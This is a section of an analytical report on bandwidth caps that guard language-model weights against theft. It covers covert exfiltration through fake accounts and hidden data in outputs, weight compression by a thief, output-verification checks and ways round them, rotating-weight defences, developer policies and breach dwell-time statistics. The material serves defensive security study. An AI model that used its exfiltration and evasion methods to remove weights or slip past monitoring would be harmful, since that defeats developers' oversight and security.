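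Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate the covert share from the number of accounts a thief could run. Their thief has broken into a server that holds unencrypted weights but has no physical access to it. The developer limits bandwidth to what customers need and checks that all outgoing data looks like normal output. The thief therefore opens fake customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the answers they receive. The transfer time in days is

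T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

- M is the size of the weights in bits.
- c is the compressed size as a fraction of the original.
- E is the output each user receives per day, in bits.
- N is the number of accounts the thief uses each day.
- s is the fraction of the output that can carry hidden data.

If the defender has the same chance p of detecting the theft each day, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T.

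The inputs are rough estimates for a model like GPT-4. Brown and Mazeika presented an early version of the work, *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, in 2024, which helps explain the choice of model. The weights consist of 1.8 trillion parameters at two bytes each, or 28.8 trillion bits. Each user receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users, of whom at most 0.2 percent, or 200,000, could be fake before the developer easily noticed. They set the hidden fraction at 0.1 because earlier research hid up to 5 bits in a word, which takes up about 40 bits.

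With these values, the thief can remove 4.8 billion bits, or 600 MB, a day. Stealing the full weights takes 6,000 days, more than 16 years. If the thief can compress them 32-fold without ruining the model, the theft takes 187.5 days. Only experiments can establish whether that much compression is possible. Brown and colleagues plot their results as curves. The table gives numbers calculated from their inputs and adds a higher chance of detection for comparison.

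| Daily output per user | Compression | Transfer time | Thief succeeds if p = 0.1% | Thief succeeds if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | None | 6,000 days | 0.2% | Practically 0% |
| Text only | 32-fold | 187.5 days | 83% | 15% |
| Text and one image | None | 118 days | 89% | 31% |
| Text and one image | 32-fold | 3.7 days | 99.6% | 96% |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of voice | None | 5.9 days | 99.4% | 94% |

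Sending each user a single 1.5 MB image shortens the theft more than compressing the weights 32-fold does, because the image contains 50 times as much data as ten pages of text. If each user also received half an hour of video, even the uncompressed weights would take less than four hours to steal. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that generate images and sound, so that only text has to leave the machines that hold its weights. This would not help if one model produced text, images and sound.

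The text-only case is closer to Rinberg's estimate than it seems. One hundred million users who each receive 240,000 bits a day receive 3 TB in total, so a thief who could use all of that output would need 1.2 days to take 3.6 TB of weights. The figure of 6,000 days assumes that the thief can use only one five-thousandth of the output, which is a tenth of what 0.2 percent of the accounts receive.

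The delay is shorter with more recent figures. At the same 600 MB a day, stealing the 1.05 TB model would take 1,750 days uncompressed, or 109 days if the thief could compress it to half a bit per parameter, as in the 32-fold case. Services have also grown. OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, and 0.2 percent of 800 million is 1.6 million accounts. That many accounts could take the compressed model in two weeks. However, not every weekly user is active every day, and a developer might notice 1.6 million fake accounts more easily than 200,000.

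### How much depends on the assumed chance of detection

Brown and colleagues assumed a value for p, the daily chance of detection, rather than measuring it. They chose 0.1 percent because they expect a thief to adjust the activity to keep the risk low, and they call the value highly situational. At 0.1 percent, detection takes 1,000 days on average, compared with 100 days at 1 percent. To have an even chance of stopping the compressed text-only theft, the defender would need an average detection time of about 270 days. The formula does not determine whether a real developer would detect a theft faster or slower than that.

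The formula holds p constant however active the thief is, a limitation that Brown and colleagues acknowledge. More accounts therefore always help the thief, up to the assumed maximum of 200,000. If p instead rose in proportion to the number of accounts, a thief with 20,000 accounts would face a daily risk of 0.01 percent for 1,875 days and have the same 83 percent chance of success as a thief with 200,000.

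In this model, any detection before the last piece has left counts as a failure for the thief, so the defender's response effectively takes no time. This makes little difference for a theft that lasts 187.5 days, since a response time of one week would raise the thief's chances by less than one percentage point. It matters a great deal for the 3.7-day theft, because a defender who needs four days to respond would be too late whatever the value of p.

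Errors in the other inputs multiply, so if the size of the weights, the output per user, the number of accounts and the hidden fraction could each be wrong by a factor of three, the 187.5 days could be anything from 2.3 days to more than 40 years. Brown and colleagues try ranges for some inputs but do not estimate how likely each value is. They also leave out the computing work needed to compress the weights on the developer's own servers, which could expose the thief before any data leaves.

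## Experiments that shorten or lengthen the delay

Experiments can replace some of these assumptions with measurements. Each one changes a term in the formula T = size / (cap × covert share), so its result scales the delay. A thief can reduce the size by compressing the weights. A developer can lower the cap by compressing customers' answers and reduce the covert share by checking those answers. The developer can also keep changing the weights so that pieces stolen at different times do not fit together.

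### Compression by the thief

Developers already compress models by storing each weight less precisely. This compression is lossy, so the exact original values cannot be recovered. The compressed model still has to answer customers quickly and well, so established methods only shrink it to about a quarter of its original size. Brown and colleagues tested how much further a thief could compress a model, since a thief can accept severe damage if more training repairs it after the theft.

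The method replaces small groups of weights with the closest match from a short list of patterns, so the thief sends only the list and each match's position in it. After the theft, the thief rebuilds approximate weights and trains the model on ordinary text until it works again. The table shows how two small public models scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25 percent.

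| Model | Bits per parameter | Reduction in size | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5% |

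At 1.15 bits, the smaller model lost only 1.6 percentage points. The repair took 1 billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of the 7 trillion used in the original training. Random weights given the same repair scored 25.6 percent, so the model's knowledge came from the compressed weights, not the repair.

Compression does some damage that the exam score doesn't measure. Brown and colleagues also measured how well the model predicts ordinary web text. At 1.15 bits, the typical probability it gave to the correct next token was about a third lower than before compression.

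The larger model did much worse. At 1.5 bits it lost about half of its advantage over guessing and scored below the uncompressed 1.5-billion-parameter model, which anyone can download for free. However, its repair used only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many as the smaller model's, even though it is nearly five times as large. So the experiment cannot show whether the larger model is harder to compress or just needed more repair.

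Brown and colleagues claim 16-fold to 100-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs". The 16-fold figure is generous, since going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. The 100-fold figure comes from Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, whose weights stayed close to their original values even at 0.1 bits per parameter. In another family of models, the error in the weights also fell as the models grew, which is a reason to expect large models to compress better. But a model with a small average error in its weights may still not work, and they did not test whether the compressed Llama-3-70B could perform any task.

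Their calculation of theft times uses 32-fold compression, slightly more than the strongest setting they tested on tasks. The smaller model lost 8 points at that tested setting.

The 1.05 TB example model already uses only 8 bits per parameter, so a thief gains less from compressing it. At 1.15 bits it would be 151 GB, a sevenfold reduction, and the four-week cap would delay the thief by four days. At about 2 bits, the delay would be seven days. For a defender with a mean detection time of 10 days and a response time of one day, shortening the transfer from four weeks to four days cuts the chance of stopping the theft from 93 to 26 percent.

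Brown and colleagues found that training a model to resist compression made its weights only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. If the compressed file grew by the same percentage, the four-day transfer would take 3 to 10 hours longer.

### Compression by the defender

A developer can use compression too, because smaller answers allow a lower cap. Text is predictable and therefore compresses much better than weights.

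In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used language models to compress the answers of other language models. They used arithmetic coding, which takes about −log₂ p bits to encode a token that the compressing model gives probability p. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10 bits. A computer on the other side of the capped connection runs the same compressing model to restore the exact text, then sends it to the customer.

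On a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, general-purpose compression programs reduced the text to between 36 and 49 percent of its original size. The language model Mistral-7B reduced it to 17 percent, or 10 percent with LoRA add-ons trained on the topic of each conversation. On a second collection, the model's figures were 18 and 9 percent. A developer who sends uncompressed text could therefore lower the cap about tenfold, but one who already uses a general-purpose program could lower it only four or five times.

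This method does not reduce quality, because customers receive the same words. However, the two computers must calculate exactly the same probabilities, and a tiny rounding difference between them can garble the rest of an answer. Rinberg and colleagues consider this an unsolved problem for computers that are not closely matched.

The best results correspond to about 1.4 to 1.5 bits per token, well above the 0.1 bits that Greenblatt called optimistic. At 1.5 bits, the six months of Google output estimated earlier would take up 11 to 36 TB, compared with 0.7 to 2.4 TB at 0.1 bits. Even the low end is larger than the weights of a 10 TB model, so this compression would not give Google the near-guarantee Greenblatt hoped for.

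Developers can compress output further if they are willing to change the answers. Rinberg and colleagues asked Claude Opus, Anthropic's large model, to solve competition mathematics problems and then restate each solution as briefly as possible. Arithmetic coding reduced the original solutions to 7.3 percent of their size and the short versions to 3.9 percent. Choosing the most compressible of ten short versions lowered this to 3.4 percent. The short versions were about a quarter as long as the originals. Accuracy stayed at around 70 percent, but nobody tested whether people found the short versions as clear or useful.

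The most extreme method sends only ten bits. Claude Haiku, a small model outside the cap, drafts an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it. Opus answers them from inside the cap, and Haiku revises its draft. The ten bits are 0.06 to 0.37 percent of a full answer from Opus.

The exchange loses a lot of quality. Among problems that Opus could solve and Haiku could not, it let Haiku solve 23 to 72 percent on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. Haiku did almost as well on most tests when it answered its own questions, so much of the gain came from extra reasoning and not from Opus. Opus had also seen the correct answers in these runs. A more realistic version, in which Opus had to work out its own solution and a judge could end the questioning early, did worse on all eight tests.

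For a service that sends 1 TB of text a day, exact compression to 10 percent of the text's original size would allow a cap of 100 GB a day and extend the theft of the 1.05 TB model from about one day to 10.5 days. Short rewrites at 3.4 percent would need only 34 GB a day and would fit under the four-week cap with about 10 percent to spare. However, a result from mathematics problems may not hold for letters, stories or advice.

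### Checking answers against a trusted copy

A lower bandwidth cap limits how much data can leave but not what that data contains. The output check that Rinberg and colleagues proposed in 2025 limits how much data a thief can hide in ordinary-looking answers.

A language model picks each token by a random draw, using a starting number called a seed. The same model, prompt and seed should produce the same token again. The developer records every prompt, answer and seed. A separate, trusted server re-runs a random sample of these prompts and looks for tokens that the model should not have picked.

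Honest runs do not always match, because computers round numbers differently depending on their hardware and workload. In the experiments, about 2 percent of tokens could vary for this reason. The check has to accept these variations, so a thief can use them to send data. If the check accepts k tokens at some point in an answer, the thief's choice there can convey at most log₂ k bits, which is zero for one token and one bit for two.

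Rinberg and colleagues tested the check on four public models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. Their 0.5 percent limit on hidden data comes from the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. At that limit, theft would take at least 200 times as long as it would if the thief could use all the traffic. The 0.5 percent figure is an upper bound calculated from honest answers, so a real thief might leak less.

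The slowdown is smaller for a thief who was already being careful. A thief who previously used 5 percent of the traffic would have to slow down tenfold, and one who used 1 percent only twofold.

The false-positive rate, the share of honest tokens that the check wrongly flags, is less certain. Rinberg and colleagues give it as below 1 percent in their summary but as 0.01 percent in their list of results. At 1 percent, an honest answer of 500 tokens would contain five false alarms on average. At 0.01 percent, there would be an average of one in every 20 such answers. Either way, a large service would have to combine evidence from many answers before accusing anyone, and the paper leaves the method to the developer.

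Checking answers takes less computation than producing them, because the trusted server can process a finished text in one pass instead of word by word. The server also needs to check only a sample. If 1 percent of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one. A sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100, which gives investigators more examples to examine.

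The 200-fold slowdown applies only if the thief tries to pass the check. A thief who ignores the check can still take the 1.05 TB model through a 1 TB daily allowance in about a day, or in less than four hours after compressing it to 1.15 bits per parameter. The developer has to either notice the failed checks and cut the connection within that time, or hold back each answer until the check is complete, which makes customers wait.

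The check also relies on several conditions:

- The thief has not taken over the trusted server or altered the records.
- The thief cannot predict which answers the server will check.
- The thief cannot choose the seeds.
- No data leaves by another route, such as the timing of the answers.

An intruder who controls the main servers may be able to break some of these conditions, so the developer has to protect the checking system separately. The experiments also left out speculative decoding, a common way to speed up models, which could give a thief more room to hide data.

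### Weights that keep changing

Brown and colleagues also tested a defence that Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2023. It relies on the fact that different sets of weights can produce exactly the same model, much as 6 × 4 and 12 × 2 give the same result. In parts of a language model, only the product of two tables of numbers, A and B, affects the output. The developer can pick a third table, O, that has an inverse, and replace A with AO⁻¹ and B with OB:

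(AO⁻¹)(OB) = AB

The model's answers stay the same, but its stored weights change. If the developer picks a new O every day, a piece of A stolen on Monday should not fit a piece of B stolen on Tuesday. Under the four-week cap, a thief can take 3.6 percent of the 1.05 TB model before the next change, or about a quarter of it after compressing the weights to 1.15 bits per parameter. If the defence worked perfectly, the thief could never complete the model by combining pieces stolen on different days.

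However, the thief can try to convert the pieces back to a common form. Brown and colleagues took a changed layer (one of the many processing stages in a model) from Qwen2.5-1.5B and inserted it into the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B. A few dozen training steps realigned it. Recovering all of a model's layers at once was much harder.

The second result does not make the defence safe, because a thief could realign the layers one at a time. Brown and colleagues outlined this attack but did not carry it through to a complete working model, and they concluded that the defence is not enough on its own. Adding noise to the weights made realignment nearly 50 percent less accurate and lowered MMLU performance by 6 percent, but they expect a skilled attacker to filter out the noise. Until someone tests the attack on a whole model, a developer cannot count on any extra delay from this defence.

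Brown and colleagues preferred a hidden watermark that records when and where a copy of the weights was in use. It survived a short round of further training, but they did not test it against deliberate removal. A watermark can help trace a stolen model but does not slow the theft.

### The combined effect on the four-week cap

The table combines the results for a service whose uncompressed answers just fit under the four-week cap. The last two columns show the chance that a defender who needs one day to respond stops a thief who compresses the weights to 1.15 bits per parameter.

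| Defence | T, weights not compressed | T, weights compressed | Chance of stopping the compressed theft, mean detection time 10 days | Same, mean detection time 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-week cap only | 28 days | 4 days | 26% | 1% |
| Answers compressed and cap lowered tenfold | 280 days | 40 days | 98% | 10% |
| Four-week cap, with the output check holding the thief to 0.5% | 15 years | 2.2 years | Over 99.9% | 89% |

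The delays from the two defences cannot be multiplied to give a 2,000-fold delay. Exact compression preserves every word of an answer, including the words a thief chose in order to hide data, so a thief who stays within the limits of the output check can hide as much per answer as before. Compression mainly helps against a thief who ignores the check, because it lowers the total amount of data that can leave in a day.

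The delays are much shorter for a service that sends 1 TB of text a day. With exact compression and a cap of 100 GB a day, a thief who uses the whole allowance needs 10.5 days for the full weights and 1.5 days for the compressed ones. A thief who stays within the output check can hide 5 GB a day and needs 210 days for the full weights and 30 days for the compressed ones.

All these figures are extrapolated from small models to one with 1.05 trillion parameters, 700 times as many as the model that still worked after 14-fold compression and 35 times as many as the largest model in the output check. The table also assumes the same detection rate for every thief, although one who hides data in normal answers is probably harder to notice than one who fills the connection.

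The experiments in the three papers help to estimate T, but they don't measure how long people take to notice a theft or respond to it. None of the papers describes a full theft against a working cap with a team trying to stop it.

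## What developers, standards and forecasters claim for caps

Most public statements about bandwidth caps describe what caps should achieve, not how quickly staff notice and stop a large transfer, which a developer that runs a cap could measure. Some describe a cap as an alarm, because a theft causes unusual traffic that the defender can block. Others describe it as a time buffer that slows the transfer enough for the defender to find the thief. The most ambitious claim is that a cap can be a barrier, so tight that the thief cannot take the weights in a useful time even if nobody notices.

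### Anthropic's preliminary cap

Anthropic announced its cap in May 2025 alongside the model Claude Opus 4. The cap was one of more than 100 security controls under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a standard in the company's safety policy. Anthropic adopted the standard as a precaution and had not established that the model needed it.

Anthropic called the controls "preliminary" and described them mainly as an alarm. If unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is stealing weights, security systems can block the traffic. The company also hoped to use the cap later to slow theft, and expected to lower the limits until stealing the weights before detection became "very difficult", even for an attacker who had otherwise taken over much of its systems. The announcement gives neither the limit nor the size of the weights, so outsiders cannot calculate the transfer time T.

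Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes its bandwidth cap as more experimental than the company's other main controls, many of which follow established practice. The company sees the cap as a step towards keeping the weights on an air-gapped network, which has no outside connection, if that ever becomes necessary. Setting up the cap also forced the company to trace how data leaves its systems, which it says improved detection and response. A developer could gain that benefit even from a loose cap.

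Anthropic also wrote that it was still working to reduce exceptions and bypasses to its security controls. It did not say whether any of them affected the cap. A single uncapped route out would be enough to defeat the cap.

Some press coverage claimed more than Anthropic did. The summary above the article by Crouse (2025), *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, stated that the limit on outbound traffic was there "to prevent anyone from stealing the entire model weights", but Anthropic had not claimed that the limit would block theft completely.

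### The attackers Anthropic had in mind

ASL-3 is meant to protect the weights against most attackers, including criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes about ten non-state groups with state-level resources and state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. Anthropic excluded them because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not greatly increase the harm they could do. In RAND's terms, the standard covers roughly OC1 to OC3 and leaves out most attackers in OC4 and OC5.

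The standard also covers employees who have no access to the systems that process model weights, but not "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it, or insiders working for a state. Anthropic does not claim that ASL-3 would stop employees who need the weights, though it has a separate control for them. They must identify themselves with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access expires automatically.

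In late 2025 a critic argued that Anthropic was probably violating this standard. The company had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, but its models run in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. With a senior executive's support, an espionage team at one of these companies would have almost unlimited physical access to the servers and could probably extract the weights. The critic thought an attempt unlikely, giving about a 6 percent chance that any of the three would consider it worth the risk within a year.

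Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that ASL-3 protections applied to all the company's deployment environments, including cloud services, and that it had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships. Another Anthropic employee argued that the standard did not cover the scenario because it excluded sophisticated insiders, which he thought could include people at partner companies. The critic answered that most readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. The employee kept to his reading but said he would push for clearer wording or a revision in the policy's next version.

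Another participant pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that its own staff cannot access customer data, and that outside reviewers had found no gaps in the design. The critic doubted that current data centre hardware could withstand a skilled team with unlimited physical access. Neither side published evidence about how Anthropic's weights are protected at its partners' sites, so the dispute remained unresolved.

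The dispute matters for caps because a cap has to cover every site that holds a copy of the weights. Anthropic's list of security controls that its partners must have includes audit logs, penetration testing and access approval but not bandwidth caps, although the list may not be complete. A cap would not stop the critic's hypothetical thieves, because people who can physically handle a server do not need its network connection to steal the weights.

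### Later statements by Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has since replaced the policy in dispute with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. In the accompanying Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) promised protections at least as rigorous as those it already had under ASL-3, but said it could not guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. The public roadmap gives no bandwidth limit, and Anthropic has removed some details from it to avoid helping attackers.

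Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a plan to simulate, at very small scale, research on isolated networks with a few limited remote connections. In May 2026 the company wrote that, after early discussions, it doubted such networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. It had not concentrated on the physical security that such a network would need, but it planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments "in the near future".

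Anthropic also built a prototype that checks whether answers from its live service come from a particular set of weights. The prototype resembles the output check that Rinberg and colleagues tested, but its purpose is to detect tampering with the model. Anthropic has not reported how much hidden data a thief could get past it.

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* describes a different kind of limit, in which the company's research systems block outgoing connections by default and allow only approved paths. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in July that OpenAI had also air-gapped parts of its infrastructure. An approved list restricts where data can go but does not slow it down, so a thief who manages to use an approved path over a fast link could still take the weights in minutes. The list works well with bandwidth caps, however, because a developer with fewer permitted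 exits has fewer to cap.

### A hardware barrier in the SL5 standard

The clearest proposal for a barrier comes from *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for defending against the most capable states. Security Level 5 (SL5) is RAND's term for security that could plausibly stop an OC5 operation. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI developers and security specialists, published version 0.1 in March 2026. According to the group's web page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at leading AI developers does not reach SL5.

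In the draft, the weights sit in "Weight Enclaves", isolated groups of computers that each occupy a single site. The enclaves belong to a larger network that has no connection to the outside world. The cap limits data passing from an enclave into this larger network, so a thief who got the weights past the cap would still have to get them out of the larger network.

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap so that it prevents theft "even if attempts go undetected". They also call for traffic monitoring and incident response, but the cap is supposed to hold if these fail. T therefore has to be longer than the shelf life of the weights, and the detection time D does not matter.

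The proposal assumes that the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave. If they are not, the standard calls for other controls. Greenblatt gave his 2024 proposal, which relied on a similar assumption, about a 25 percent chance of cheaply preventing theft over the network. Earlier calculations showed that this assumption fails for a very large public service unless the developer can compress its output far more than experiments have so far achieved.

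The draft has a more favourable case in mind. Its main example is a developer that uses its best model to automate its own AI research, and its network has no publicly accessible components. Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the output further:

- Keep systems that need large amounts of data inside the enclave.
- Remove the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves.
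- Send out only summaries or totals.
- Let the protected model write a general plan, which a less capable model outside carries out in detail.

The draft calls for a limit that makes theft "infeasible within acceptable time scales". It does not set that limit in bytes per day, and lists the specific thresholds among its open questions.

Suppose a cap has to delay theft of the 1.05 TB model for two years, and the thief can compress the weights to 1.15 bits per parameter, or 151 GB. The limit would then be about 0.2 GB a day, enough for about 100 million tokens of uncompressed output at two bytes each, or 1.1 billion at the 1.5 bits per token that Rinberg and colleagues achieved. OpenAI's developer interface alone probably produced several hundred times as many tokens a day in October 2025.

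An internal research programme might fit under this limit or outgrow it. If each running copy of the model wrote 50 tokens a second around the clock, the compressed output of about 250 copies would reach the limit. A company with thousands of automated researchers would have to keep most of their output inside the enclave. The limit for a 10 TB model would be almost ten times higher, if a thief could compress its weights by the same factor.

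The limit would also restrict training. Sites that train a model together exchange large amounts of data, and the draft requires any transfer above the limit to travel on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make such training infeasible and ask for alternatives. They thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others, for contributing, but note that this does not imply endorsement of everything in the draft. The acknowledgment therefore does not show that either company has installed or agreed to such a cap.

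### The two-month test in AI 2027

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of measures for general-purpose AI systems, recommends bandwidth limits to "increase the detection window". This is a more modest goal than blocking theft, and the catalogue does not specify how long the window should be.

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, describes a race between the leading American and Chinese AI companies through the end of 2027. Dean's security forecast for the scenario rates the companies by whether they have a 95 percent chance of stopping a given class of attacker from stealing a leading model's weights in under two months.

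If an attacker who has already broken in needs 60 days to transfer the weights, and the defender needs one day to respond, meeting this definition requires a mean detection time of about 20 days. That gives the defender a 95 percent chance of stopping the theft, assuming a constant detection rate as in the earlier calculations. A company that keeps most attackers out could meet the definition with slower detection.

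The forecast also lists how fast a thief would have to move data. The last two columns of the table convert this rate into a daily amount and a transfer time.

| Date in the forecast | Size of the weights | Rate per month | Rate per day | Transfer time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 4 TB | 1 TB | 33 GB | 4 months |
| December 2026 | 8 TB | 2.5 TB | 83 GB | 3.2 months |
| April 2027 | 10 TB | 5 TB | 167 GB | 2 months |
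| August 2027 | 8 TB | 4 TB | 133 GB | 2 months |
| December 2027 | 5 TB | 2.5 TB | 83 GB | 2 months |

The first two rates do not match the two-month definition. A thief would have to move 4 TB a month, not 2.5 TB, to take 8 TB in two months. The later rows also show that a given cap provides less delay as models shrink. Dean expects automated research to produce more efficient models during 2027, so the developer has to halve the limit between April and December to keep the same delay.

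A service that sends out 1 TB of text a day could not run under any of these limits without compression. Lossless compression would reduce this to about 100 GB a day, which fits under the limits for April and August 2027 but not the others. The forecast assumes one byte per parameter, but a thief who could also compress the weights, to 1.15 bits per parameter, would need less than nine days for a transfer that is supposed to take two months.

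The forecast does not treat the cap as sufficient against a state. Dean calls restricting high-bandwidth connections out of data centres the main challenge in defending against OC3 attackers, and expects American and Chinese companies to tackle it in 2026. In the scenario, China still steals Agent-2, the most advanced American model, in early 2027. The fictional American company then strengthens its security to withstand OC4 attackers and, with government help, OC5 attackers by the end of the year. These events illustrate the forecast's assumptions and are not evidence of how well a real cap would work.

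### What security professionals expected

Dean based parts of the forecast on anonymous polls at two AI security workshops. The first, in Berkeley in November 2024, had 30 participants, of whom 27 answered.

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal leading AI model weights from a US company before 2030 | 21 | 4 | 2 |
| No AI company will achieve SL5 for its weights without legal pressure or strong incentives, and government help | 17 | 5 | 5 |
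| With top government priority and over $100 billion, SL5 for an entire leading AI project would take less than six months | 6 | 6 | 15 |

The second poll, held online in January 2025, had only 10 participants. They gave a 46.9 percent chance that the US government would find out within a month if a state stole leading American model weights in 2027. Dean raised this estimate for the scenario because he expected the government to be watching more closely by then.

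If discovery came at a constant rate, a 46.9 percent chance of discovery within a month would mean an average of about 47 days to discovery, more than twice the 20 days that the two-month test requires. The comparison is loose, because the company might notice before the government did. The question also concerned a theft that had already succeeded, when discovery leaves no lead time.

Most poll respondents expected a state to succeed eventually, but the polls are weak evidence about caps. The groups were small, people who attend AI security workshops may worry about theft more than other specialists, and none of the published questions were about bandwidth limits. The polls also predate Anthropic's announcement of its cap.

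### Evidence for each claim

The three kinds of claim need different evidence. Someone who calls a cap an alarm has to show that the defender notices unusual traffic and blocks it in time. Someone who calls it a time buffer also has to show how long the transfer would take. A developer who calls it a barrier has to show that the limit is tight enough and that no other exit exists, but doesn't need evidence about detection.

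| Claim | Made by | Evidence needed | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Anthropic, for its current cap | Share of test thefts noticed, time until blocked, number of false alarms | No test results |
| Time buffer | Anthropic, as a future aim; *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*; Dean | Limit, size of the weights, covert share, detection and response times | Dean's estimates of sizes and rates, but no measurements |
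| Barrier | Thiergart and colleagues, as a requirement | Limit, smallest useful size of the weights, necessary output, shelf life, tests of the hardware and other exits | A design without a limit or test results |

A developer has good reason to keep secret both the exact limit and the traffic level that sets off an alarm, because a thief who knew them could plan a transfer to stay below both. But the developer could publish detection times without revealing either. For example, it could have testers try to remove a dummy file as large as the weights, then report how often staff stopped them and how much of the file had left by then. The SL5 draft requires regular exfiltration tests but lets each organisation decide how often to run them.

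Anthropic may already have some of these figures. It reported simulating attacks on its systems to find weaknesses, and said that outside auditors had suggested important improvements to its early ASL-3 designs. It did not say whether anyone had tested the cap or how long its staff took to notice a simulated theft.

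## Breach statistics and laboratory incidents: how fast defenders notice and respond

Until developers publish the results of such tests, evidence on detection and response has to come from real break-ins. Security companies publish yearly statistics on the intrusions they investigate. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, also published accounts of break-ins by AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own). None of these break-ins was a theft of model weights, but the accounts give dates and times that show how long AI developers took to notice activity that their controls should have prevented.

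### How long intruders stay undiscovered

Investigators usually report dwell time, the number of days an intruder is inside a network before being discovered. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's incident response business, gives a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 days in 2024. The median had earlier fallen from 146 days in 2015 to 10 days in 2023, according to Fixed Intel.

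How long an intruder goes unnoticed depends heavily on who the intruder is and who finds them. The median was nine days when organisations discovered the intruder themselves and 25 days when an outsider told them. It was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who become a kind of insider by taking remote jobs under false names. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a program that gives spies hidden access to a network, lasted 393 days on average.

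*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes a growing split between criminals who want immediate impact and spies who want to stay as long as possible. The spies often hide in routers and other network devices that cannot run standard security software. This is a particular problem for bandwidth caps because a developer may enforce a software cap on the same kind of equipment.

Many organisations also delete their logs after 90 days, so they cannot reconstruct how a longer intrusion began. A thief who used only a tenth of the bandwidth allowed by the four-week cap would take 280 days, and 90 days of logs would never contain more than a third of the traffic.

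### Who is missing from the statistics

Mandiant's sample consists of its own investigations of targeted attacks in 2025, which took more than 500,000 hours. It includes an intrusion only if somebody discovered it and the victim then hired Mandiant. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) has the same limitation, because its more than 750 major incidents, in over 50 countries, were all at organisations that called the company's responders.

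Median dwell time covers only the intrusions that defenders discover, so it could considerably understate how long intruders go unnoticed. Suppose that 100 intruders break in and defenders eventually find 60 of them, with a median dwell time of 14 days. Defenders then found only 30 of the 100 within 14 days and never found 40. The understatement is probably largest for spies, who try hardest to avoid discovery.

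Ransomware shortens median dwell times because attackers reveal themselves when they demand payment for the data they have locked or stolen. In 44 percent of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker, compared with 14 percent across all its investigations. Someone stealing model weights has no reason to alert the victim.

But the messages alone do not explain the low median. Leaving out every intrusion that an attacker announced would move the median only to what is now the 57th percentile, even if all of those intrusions had lasted less than 14 days. Criminals are also generally quicker and noisier than espionage groups, and there are more of them. Financially motivated groups made up 41 percent of the groups Mandiant tracked in its 2025 cases, and espionage groups 16 percent.

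### What the dwell times imply for a capped transfer

Dwell time is a proxy for the detection time D. It starts when the intruder breaks in, while D starts when the weights begin to leave. If discovery comes at a constant rate, the difference does not matter. But a large transfer could attract attention that quiet preparation did not. Investigators also saw data theft in only 40 percent of Mandiant's cases, so most of the dwell times are weak evidence of how visible a theft would be.

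The table nevertheless uses dwell times as a rough estimate of D, assuming a constant detection rate. For response time, it uses the 5.6 hours OpenAI took in July 2026 to go from an alert to the first shutdowns.

| Type of intrusion | Dwell time | Chance of stopping a one-day transfer | Chance of stopping a four-week transfer | Transfer time needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the organisation itself | 9 days (median) | 6% | 88% | 30 days |
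| All investigated intrusions | 14 days (median) | 4% | 75% | 47 days |
| Reported by an outsider | 25 days (median) | 2% | 54% | 83 days |
| Espionage | 122 days (median) | 0.4% | 15% | 406 days |
| BRICKSTORM | 393 days (average) | 0.2% | 7% | 905 days |

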